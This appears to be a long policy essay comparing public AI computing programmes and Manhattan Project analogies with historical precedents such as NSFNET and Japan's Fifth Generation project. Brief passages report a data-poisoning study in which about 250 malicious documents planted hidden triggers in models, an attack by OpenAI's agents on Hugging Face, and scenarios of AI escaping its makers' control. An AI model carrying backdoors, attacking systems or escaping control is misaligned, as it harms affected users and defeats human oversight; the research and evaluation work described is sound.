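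Other proposals aim to replace the Chinese models with American ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. This resembles the early chip orders, in which the government created a market by buying to demanding standards and let companies choose the design. The Manhattan Institute suggests that Congress grant large laboratories the antitrust protection they have requested so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would release open models on a schedule, after independent risk tests.

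Both proposals include testing, which addresses part of the safety objection. Hedlin also wants researchers to develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and hopes the United States will share them with China as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This plan would help only if the safeguards work, and the government could fund the research before it commits to the models.

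China's government may restrict open weights before America's does. In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" but also for security and control, and Webster argues that officials had not decided how to balance these goals. Beijing could have stopped any open release, but Webster thinks officials had allowed them because the releases won Chinese companies users, investors and goodwill while a shortage of chips made it hard to serve customers directly.

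Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would change officials' minds, because they already monitor the Chinese internet closely. He thinks it is entirely possible that they would act if open models became good enough at hacking to threaten Chinese interests. If they did, an American startup that builds on Chinese weights would keep the models it had already downloaded but could not count on getting new ones.

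## How does the state-led story shape public computing programmes?

President Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it, but only Congress could give it a comparable budget. A year later, the mission's director was still asking for new money. Other governments have also promised researchers public computers, often citing a famous precedent such as Bletchley Park or the physics laboratory CERN. A set of American supercomputer centres from the 1980s is a better match, though few people outside science remember them.

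### The Genesis Mission after a year

The order tells the Department of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that would connect the supercomputers at its national laboratories with commercial cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI models and eventually robotic laboratories. Scientists could train models on the data and have AI agents propose and run experiments. The aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

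The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) points out that only this department received specific instructions. The White House is supposed to coordinate the other agencies, which keep their own budgets and priorities.

The order came with no new funding, though Congress had already given the department $150 million for AI models, available until September 2026. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, a Washington think tank analysis, warned that redeploying existing resources would leave some people worse off, such as scientists who lost computer time to others.

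By November 2026 about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). They would probably have spent much of this on research anyway. The mission's director, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. The first year produced 297 projects. The latest large awards, worth $159 million, went to 12 teams working on problems such as simulating a fusion device and extracting rare-earth elements, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

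Companies have committed another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time, credits and access to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the first 24 organisations to sign agreements. Credits usually cost a company less to supply than their face value, so the figure may overstate what the companies are giving up. The companies also benefit because thousands of scientists learn to use their products.

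Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding". The White House had requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. In late November, Congress had still not passed a budget for the year, and the department was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December.

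In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital agreed to develop one data centre campus in Louisiana for about $27 billion. That sum covers buildings, power, cooling and connections, but not the AI chips. The total that agencies and companies had committed to Genesis would cover little more than a quarter of that cost, and the Senate's figure would cover less than 2 per cent.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Genesis does not need to train the world's most capable models. It mainly helps scientists use AI, including models companies have already built. The government chooses the scientific problems but depends on private suppliers for much of the technology, so its role is much smaller than invoking the Manhattan Project suggests.

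### A national resource with a small budget

The National AI Research Resource began with the more modest idea that university researchers could no longer afford the computers that AI research needs. Congress ordered a study in 2020, and the resulting task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation instead started a pilot in January 2024, using its own machines and donations from companies. Researchers apply for computing time, data or model access, and the foundation matches them with a supplier.

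Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. It was due to expire in January 2026. That September the foundation made it a long-term programme by awarding $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run it with a centre in Texas. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* states that the money pays for coordination and support and cannot be spent on research or new computers. The resource will therefore depend on what other agencies and companies choose to lend it.

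San Diego is a natural choice, because it has been sharing out scarce computers since 1985.

### The supercomputer centres and their network

In the early 1980s most American supercomputers were in weapons laboratories, other government centres and a few companies. Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, had to travel to West Germany to run his calculations on an American-made machine. After a panel led by the mathematician Peter Lax reported in 1982 that the shortage was damaging science, the National Science Foundation paid for four university centres in 1985 and soon added a fifth. The five were in San Diego, Illinois, Princeton, Cornell and Pittsburgh.

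A researcher at any American university could apply for free computing time. Centre staff could quickly grant small amounts to people who wanted to try an idea, and committees of scientists judged large requests on merit. Companies could buy time or join as paying partners. The centres spread access much more widely than ARPA had, but a committee is less likely than a single manager to back a strange idea.

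Scientists needed a way to reach the machines from their own campuses, so in 1986 the foundation linked the centres with a network called NSFNET, which used communication rules that DARPA had paid researchers to develop. The first lines carried 56,000 bits a second and soon became congested. In 1987 the foundation hired Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, which worked with IBM and the telephone company MCI. Their lines were about 27 times faster, and the companies supplied equipment and capacity cheaply because they wanted the experience. By the time the main network closed, the foundation had spent about $58 million on it.

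Two conditions on the money had large effects. A university that received a subsidised connection had to offer it to all qualified users on campus, so the network soon reached people who had never used a supercomputer. The foundation also barred purely commercial traffic from the main network. Stephen Wolff, who ran the programme, hoped this would push companies to build their own networks, and several did.

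The handover to private firms was less tidy. In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI set up a nonprofit company to run the network, and it began selling commercial service over the same lines. Rivals complained that taxpayers were subsidising a competitor. In 1992 Congress held a hearing and changed the law so that the foundation's network could carry more commercial traffic. The foundation then sponsored four exchange points where private networks could connect, gave regional networks shrinking subsidies while they found commercial suppliers, and shut the main network down on 30 April 1995.

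The public gained a fast-growing internet that businesses could use freely and that no longer needed a federal grant, but the government lost most of its power to set conditions. Merit had published detailed traffic statistics, and no one could produce equally complete ones once the traffic moved to private networks. Small providers now had to bargain with large ones, and in 1997 UUNET, one of the largest, said it would stop exchanging traffic free of charge with many of them.

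The computing centres that survived did so because private firms had little reason to give scientists free computer time. Princeton's closed within about five years, and in 1997 the National Science Foundation concentrated its supercomputing money on partnerships led by Illinois and San Diego. By then the Illinois centre had developed the Mosaic web browser, although no allocation committee had requested it.

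This history supports public computing for work that the market will not pay for, and it suggests setting conditions while the government is still paying. It gives less support to public machines that would compete with cloud companies. In 1985 hardly anyone sold network access to universities, but today anyone with money can rent AI chips.

### California's computer without a budget

California's version, CalCompute, exists only in legislation. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls for a publicly owned cloud computing system, preferably within the University of California. It sets up a 14-member consortium to plan the system, with seats for universities, trade unions and public-interest groups, and a report is due by 1 January 2027. But this part of the law does not take effect until the state funds it.

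California is so far buying more private AI than it is building public AI. The state left CalCompute out of its budget in 2026. An independent group that had been working with the responsible agency then formed a consortium with the agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The group has also asked for donations on the funding site Manifund to pay for writing its report. In June, Governor Newsom announced a contract that gives state agencies Anthropic's assistant at half price.

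CalCompute's supporters rely less on heroic history than Genesis's do. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, calls it a "public option" and points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the computing power needed for advanced AI. The consortium's director, Daniel Romo, wants to "reintroduce some democracy into this technology". Both arguments could hold even if the state had invented nothing, but they depend on whether a small public service could reduce the dominance of three very large companies. It could not do so without funding.

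### Britain and the European Union

Britain announced £300 million for its AI Research Resource on the first day of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, as UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* records. The summit took place at Bletchley Park, where government codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The choice of venue linked AI safety to a wartime state success. However, the resource's largest computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, is named after Isambard Kingdom Brunel, who built railways for private companies.

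Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened in July 2025, alongside an older machine in Cambridge. Researchers, small businesses and startups can use both for free. The Labour government shelved an £800 million project for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh in August 2024, soon after taking office, and revived it the following June with £750 million. In April 2026 a minister promised up to £2 billion for public computing until 2030 and a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

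The European Union has a larger and more scattered programme. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with staff who help startups and researchers use it. The EU and its member states are investing about €10 billion in these and related supercomputers from 2021 to 2027. The most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. The European Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, backed by a €20 billion fund, and expects private investors to share the cost. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in 2025 but had not chosen any sites by the start of 2026.

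The 69 million chip-hours needed for 10^26 operations would occupy Isambard-AI for about 17 months and JUPITER for about four, if nobody else used the machines. Neither government would accept that. But DeepSeek V3's final training run would have taken only about three weeks on the whole of Isambard-AI. Governments with machines of this size cannot keep up with the frontier developers, but they could train models good enough for serious research.

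### What would a "CERN for AI" be?

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared the gigafactories to "a CERN for AI" in February 2025. Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them wanted to pay for alone. Its founding agreement rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

People use the phrase for very different plans. In von der Leyen's version, companies and scientists share large computers and keep what they make with them. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a research institution with its own staff and estimated it would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. A third group of proposals would create a single international laboratory and ban everyone else from building the most advanced AI. Their main attraction is safety, since no competitor could pressure the laboratory into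 rushing.

CERN is a good model for sharing the cost of equipment among countries that do not fully trust one another. But its research had no commercial market, so CERN never had to outbid companies for staff or stop them from doing the same work. It can also publish everything, whereas a laboratory handling dangerous AI would have to keep its weights secret. An exclusive laboratory would have more in common with the Baruch Plan, and rivals might reject it for the same reason. All three versions were still proposals at the start of 2026.

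### Who gets computing time for safety?

The table compares what the programmes provide and what their founders have set aside for safety.

| Programme | Capacity | Money | Latest known state | Provision for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | National laboratory computers, company credits | Over $5 billion from agencies, $2.5 billion from companies | 297 projects by October 2026 | Cybersecurity and vetting of users |
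| National AI Research Resource | Time on public and donated machines | $35 million over five years for coordination | Becoming permanent | Interpretability, security and trust are among its aims |
| CalCompute | None | None from the state | Report due by 1 January 2027 | State report proposes independent testing |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 chips in Bristol, plus Cambridge | Up to £2 billion until 2030, including Edinburgh | Running since July 2025 | Priority access for the AI Security Institute |
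| EU AI factories | 19 sites, the largest with about 24,000 chips | About €10 billion, 2021 to 2027 | Sites chosen by October 2025 | General aim of trustworthy AI |
| EU gigafactories | About 100,000 chips each | €20 billion fund | Planned | General aim of trustworthy AI |

Britain has the clearest arrangement. When the government founded what is now the AI Security Institute, it promised the institute priority on public computers. One result was a study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* lists the study among the institute's work on Isambard-AI. The researchers trained models of several sizes and found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in any of them. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on a commercial model because they do not control its training data. The largest model had 13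 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the result may not hold at frontier scale.

Britain also uses the same machine to speed up commercial development. A startup backed by its £500 million Sovereign AI fund can receive up to 1 million chip-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is about eight days of the whole computer. Safety researchers have to compete with such requests for the computing time the institute does not use.

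Genesis is the weakest on safety relative to its size. The Federal Register text doesn't address how the models behave, provide for research on making AI safe, or give CAISI a role. Sokhansanj and Arnold are most concerned about biology, where better models and automated laboratories could also make it easier to enhance dangerous pathogens. When Trump signed the order, his administration had withdrawn the previous policy on research that enhances such pathogens and had not yet replaced it.

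The Energy Department could still become important for testing. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the department conduct mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems. The department has secure computers and staff used to handling weapons secrets. But it would be promoting AI through Genesis while judging whether AI was safe. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because of that conflict.

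A case from 2026 shows why testers need resources of their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and that METR relied on a model from the same family as the one that had taken part in the attack. METR may have done an excellent job, but investigators should not have to depend on free resources from the company they are investigating.

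Public computers would solve only part of this problem. METR could have used them to run an open-weight model for its analysis, but it could not have run OpenAI's own model on them unless OpenAI handed over the weights. Evaluators of closed models also need a legal right of access.

A Californian state report in November 2026 recommended that CalCompute give independent researchers the computing capacity to test advanced systems, funded by a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to outside verification bodies. Developers would help pay for the tests without choosing these testers. Romo supports the idea but calls safety oversight "such a small aspect" of what communities need.

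### What the startup advocates ask for

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that speaks for Little Tech, also wants public computing. *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure*, by its head of AI policy (Perault, 2025), proposes a national institute that would provide cloud computing to startups, researchers and agencies. It also proposes regional computing hubs, prize competitions, easier government contracts, and vouchers that startups could spend with commercial providers. Cloud companies that gave startups discounts would get better terms when selling to the government.

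Perault supports this with the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and "DARPA's creation of the internet", the version of the state-led story that gives government the most credit. In the same month, the firm told the White House that startups, not incumbents, made the best AI products. The two positions are compatible if the government pays and startups invent, but the garage story gives startups more credit than that.

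The firm's terms are lenient. Perault wants lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than model development. His institute would connect startups with people who can evaluate their models, as a service to help them improve their products. He does not suggest that startups should have to pass or publish a safety test in return for public computing time.

A government could easily require any company that trains a large model on public chips to let official evaluators examine it before release. The National Science Foundation set a similar condition when it made universities open their network connections to everyone on campus, and the universities accepted because the foundation was paying. The requirement would apply only to companies that had asked for help, so it would be hard to call it a barrier to startups.

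## Is the Manhattan Project a sound model for advanced AI?

President Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission spreads modest sums over hundreds of research projects. Some people want something much closer to the original, with the government merging or directing the leading AI laboratories and building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. They often argue that this would be safer than a race between companies. The argument has some force, but the history of the bomb supports it less than they think.

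### Proposals for one central effort

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this model in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He imagines defence contracts or a joint venture in which the laboratories "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress provides trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, though the military would not necessarily employ them. This is mainly a forecast, but he also thinks it is the only sane option. He usually opposes heavy government involvement in industry, but changed his mind about AI after working at a laboratory.

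That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 commissioners approved the report. The recommendation includes long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill the programme's orders before others. Neither measure would create one central laboratory, and the recommendation does not mention safety.

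Enthusiasm for the name has since outpaced planning. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. The more practical *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) starts from the claim that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

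In 2026 the debate turned to ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the public should own half of each large AI company, and Trump officials reportedly discussed taking shares in some of them. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes both ideas, arguing that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. In October, Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* and likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction. Public ownership would not by itself end the race, because a government that owned half of several competing companies would profit from their competition.

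So far the Trump administration has left the AI companies separate. In September 2026, Trump and six of them signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Why one project might be safer

Aschenbrenner argues that merging the leading AI companies into one project would give it time to pause for safety. If three companies are a month or two apart, a leader that pauses for three months to investigate a worrying test result loses its place, so it has a strong reason not to pause. A merged project could pause for as long as it stayed ahead of the next outsider, which he calls spending some of the lead.

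The lead may be short, since the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only a few months in hacking ability. A merged project could have a longer lead because it would pool everyone's chips, but fixing a single serious safety problem might still take all of that time.

His argument about theft is stronger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without state help, companies may be unable to keep determined governments from stealing model weights. A stolen model would also no longer be subject to its developer's precautions. But the government could help several companies guard their weights without merging the companies.

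Aschenbrenner also doesn't want a chief executive, or a nonprofit board like OpenAI's, to control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He trusts the courts, Congress and military tradition more. Gibbons's discussion of nuclear weapons is a reason for caution, because the US president alone can order their use. Unless Congress wrote new limits, a central project might replace a few powerful executives with one president. Aschenbrenner does suggest the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials.

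### Why it might provoke a war

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI. They picture a desert compound full of chips and easy to see by satellite. China would face permanent American dominance if the project succeeded, or a shared disaster if the Americans lost control of their AI. They think China would sabotage the project first, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They expect this threat to deter any country from trying for a monopoly, and call the standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

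Companies' data centres are just as visible, so this danger already exists. But a government project would add a public aim, and "racing to and acquiring" AGI would be hard to present as defensive.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts by accepting the assumptions behind the race, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that every government knows this. A nuclear-armed rival would then have good reason to attack before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat the world's armies could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, and they would have little time to develop safeguards because such a large lead would require very fast progress. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower the rest of their own country. If the military advantage came gradually, rivals could keep up, and there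 would be less reason for a crash project.

They conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, which they illustrate with payoffs. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and to race otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

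These numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 for winning alone. It reflects Katzke and Futerman's belief that even the winner would probably suffer a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. If winning alone were worth 9, a country would have to be more than 50 per cent confident in its rival's restraint before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, the country would race whatever its rival did. Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree mostly about how much winning alone is worth.

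The objections apply more strongly to a race than to a merger intended to allow more caution. But from the outside, a foreign government could not tell a cautious project from an aggressive one. It would need inspectors inside, which would be hard to combine with the secrecy Aschenbrenner wants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, more likely to become a war.

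### How AI differs from the bomb

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina argued that the project worked because the science was ready, the goal was clear, the experts were together, the money was almost unlimited and the fear was real. They thought none of these conditions properly applied to AI. Some of these conditions now apply to AI.

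By 1942 physicists had about fifty years of atomic and nuclear research to draw on, so most of the project's money went to engineering problems, such as separating the rare kind of uranium that a bomb needs from the common kind. AI developers had no comparably settled science in 2019. Since then they have found that they can reliably produce more capable models by training larger networks on more data and then letting them practise on tasks with checkable answers. The difference has shrunk for building AI, but much less for controlling it, because nobody can work out from a model's design how it will behave.

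Some of the atomic bomb's designers worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton recalled in a 1959 magazine interview that he would have accepted a risk of no more than three in a million, and calculations suggested that the risk was lower. AI developers have no equations that could give them a comparable estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control.

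Researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI, whereas everyone at the first bomb test in 1945 knew at once that it had worked. The commission's definition starts with systems "as good as or better than" humans and ends with systems that surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A September 2026 order blurred the terms further by making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI of every kind (Sophia Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). A project without a clear finish also has no obvious point at which to stop and let outsiders check the result.

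Talent has become more concentrated, but not in one organisation. In the 1930s many of Europe's best physicists fled to the United States, and the war put most of the relevant experts to work on one goal. Today a handful of competing companies employ many of the leading AI researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a large share of the top researchers are Chinese nationals. A project would lose expertise if it excluded them, but admitting them would raise the same suspicions about spying that the project's supporters voice.

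Spending has changed most. Martin and Halina put the Manhattan Project's $2 billion at about $30 billion in 2019 money, which is close to $40 billion now. They thought only a wealthy government, probably at war, would spend that much on a single technical project. That claim already needed qualifying, since Aschenbrenner notes that the B-29 bomber cost more than the bomb. In early 2026 Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year, Google's parent Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Most of this was for AI. The table compares these plans with the Manhattan Project, assuming an American economy of about $32 trillion.

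| Spending | Amount in today's money | Share of one year's US GDP now |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, whole cost | About $40 billion | 0.1% |
| Manhattan Project's peak year, scaled to today's economy | About $125 billion | 0.4% |
| Meta's Louisiana data centre campus, without chips | $27 billion | 0.1% |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, planned capital spending in 2026 | $490–520 billion | About 1.6% |

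The three companies together planned to spend the cost of the Manhattan Project roughly every month. This comparison slightly overstates their AI effort, because the figures include warehouses and foreign sites, and rivals duplicate one another's work. Even so, by early 2025 a single venture, OpenAI's Stargate, had commitments of roughly $100 billion a year. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, compares this with the peak shares of both Manhattan and Apollo. Bigger AI models do not need government funding. Public money would probably do more for safety research, and $5 billion for that research would equal about 1 per cent of the three companies' planned spending.

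The last difference Martin and Halina identify is that the Manhattan Project responded to a threat from Nazi Germany. American officials now describe competition with China in similar terms, but the legal commentary site CAFE points out that the United States has not declared war on anyone. During the war, the government hid the bomb's cost in the War Department's budget and kept the project secret from most of Congress. Congress openly authorised the Apollo programme and funded the Human Genome Project. A peacetime AI project should follow those examples, because members of Congress cannot ask about safety in a programme they do not know about.

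The government owned the Manhattan Project and controlled its research patents, whereas the Genesis Mission depends on technology that companies own, as Zhang Zhipeng (2025) argues in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*. Officials could simply order a delay to the bomb, but to delay a company's model they would first need a law or a contract that allowed it.

### What the popular story leaves out

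Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Its advisers expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the workers and materials for other weapons. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) accepts that American scientists were right to act on what they knew in 1942. But by late 1944 Allied investigators had found German papers showing that Germany had no bomb, and the Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience.

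Chinese AI companies are real competitors, so this race is less imaginary than the race against Germany was. But their progress does not show that Beijing is running a secret crash programme for superintelligence, and CAFE suggests that China is putting much of its effort into industrial robots and freely available models. Anyone who uses the Chinese threat to justify a centralised project should have to show regularly how close China is, and say in advance what would change if the threat turned out to be small.

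The scientists also had little say over how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a group at the University of Chicago under James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder. In July, 70 people signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. But the scientists were divided. A panel that included Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had advised that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

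A central AI project would have safety researchers too, but they would probably advise while others decided. Today a researcher who disagrees with one company can move to another or start a new one, as Anthropic's founders did. With only one project, quitting would mean leaving the field, so its staff would need someone with the power to stop a release and a protected way to warn Congress.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy kept its details from Vice President Harry Truman until he became president, but it did not keep out spies. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb in August 1949. Even with this information, Soviet engineers had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and the work took four years. Someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, so a leak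 from an AI project could cause harm much sooner.

Katzke and Futerman think a central AI project has no good outcome, because China will keep pace if its spies can get in and may attack if they cannot. Secrecy would also make it harder for independent testers to find mistakes, which is a serious drawback when the secrecy might not keep spies out.

International control failed as well. The Baruch Plan grew out of a March 1946 report by a group advising the State Department, which wanted an international body to own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In July, while the talks continued, the United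 States tested two bombs in the Pacific. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted in December, which effectively ended the plan. Stalin had already begun a large bomb programme, so he might have refused any version.

Aschenbrenner's plan follows the same order. The United States and its allies would build superintelligence first and then share its peaceful benefits with countries that gave up their own projects. He cites the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as models, but the agency dates from 1957 and the treaty from 1968, when several countries already had bombs. He could reply that superintelligence would give the winner so large a lead that other countries could not refuse the offer. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to use sabotage to prevent such a lead.

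Countries would be more likely to agree on limits before any of them had something to give up. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That seems doubtful, since companies use the same kinds of chips and data centres to serve customers and to train their next models. Inspectors would probably have to monitor how companies used their largest chip clusters.

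### The electricity grid as a rival comparison

Martin and Halina suggest comparing AI with the electricity grid instead. Private companies built the grid piece by piece while people argued about its form and who should control it, and it needed public regulation before it could work on a large scale. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* adds that electricity became essential to every modern army without a Manhattan Project, and that the government mostly bought it from others.

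The comparison with electrification fits a technology that is spreading through thousands of businesses, and it suggests duller but useful safety measures. In 1894 an engineer backed by insurers worried about fires founded what became Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. The insurers paid when equipment failed, so they had a reason to want honest results. Insurers could fund AI evaluators in a similar way if developers had to insure against the harm their models cause.

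The electricity industry is also an example of how long voluntary rules can last. After a 1965 blackout affected about 30 million people in the United States and Canada, power companies set up a council to write reliability standards. Compliance remained voluntary until Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, two years after another blackout affected about 50 million people. The accord that Trump signed with the AI companies is still voluntary.

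The comparison with electricity also has limits. Unlike a power station, an AI model can be stolen by copying a file and can pursue goals. Engineers could restore electricity after each blackout and study what had gone wrong, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people may get only one chance to keep control of a superintelligence. Regulators of frontier AI would need mandatory standards before the first disaster, whereas the electricity industry got them only after about forty years and two huge blackouts.

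## Do these stories change policy, or only justify it?

A story about past breakthroughs might persuade people to support a policy, or people who already want the policy might choose a story that helps to promote it. Anyone who hopes that better history would lead to better AI policy needs to know which happens more often. A completed example comes from the 1980s, when American and European governments and companies put about $3 billion into computing programmes after hearing that the Japanese state was about to win the race to build thinking machines.

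### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which many people credited with planning the country's post-war growth, presented a ten-year computing project at a conference in Tokyo. Engineers counted four generations of computers, from vacuum tubes to very dense chips. The project aimed to build a fifth, which would reason from facts and rules and which people could use in ordinary Japanese. Work began in 1982. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) puts the budget at $500 million and calls the project the first of Japan's post-war national computing projects to focus on basic research. The project included no plans for commercial products.

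Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University had developed expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. In a keynote speech in Tokyo, he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. Back home, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. Garvey argues that AI researchers had broken so many promises that new ones no longer raised money, whereas a foreign threat might. Feigenbaum may also have believed the warning.

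In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge would become the main source of wealth, that Japan, with few natural resources, had to dominate the knowledge industry, and that the United States risked becoming "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". This was a state-led story about another country's government. Its origin claim was that the ministry had produced Japan's success, and its transfer claim was that the same planning would work for AI. The story was partly true, since Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips.

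Some readers were sceptical at the time. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, pointed out that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had claimed in 1958 to be close to much the same achievements. John McCarthy, founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, described the project in his draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) as one attempt by Japan to stop copying and do its own share of science. But the alarm spread well beyond America. In *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a review for a New Zealand newspaper, Birss called the book "a call to arms", and the British edition carried an endorsement from the electronics entrepreneur Clive Sinclair.

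### How DARPA used the threat

DARPA, formerly ARPA, responded with the Strategic Computing programme. The agency commissioned a history of the programme, then withdrew its support before the historians had finished. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the resulting book, uses successive drafts of the programme's plan to show how its justification changed.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wrote the first draft of the agency's Strategic Computing plan in September 1982. He asked for up to $730 million over six years for microelectronics, supercomputers and AI, and cited competition with Japan as the reason. By the May 1983 draft, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival, but the three research areas had hardly changed. Kahn believed that American universities had more talent than money, and he wanted to fund them whoever the rival was. He wrote his first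 draft before Feigenbaum and McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, so the book cannot have given him the idea.

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, went to Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and heading in the wrong direction. He used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later, and he admitted doing so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress.

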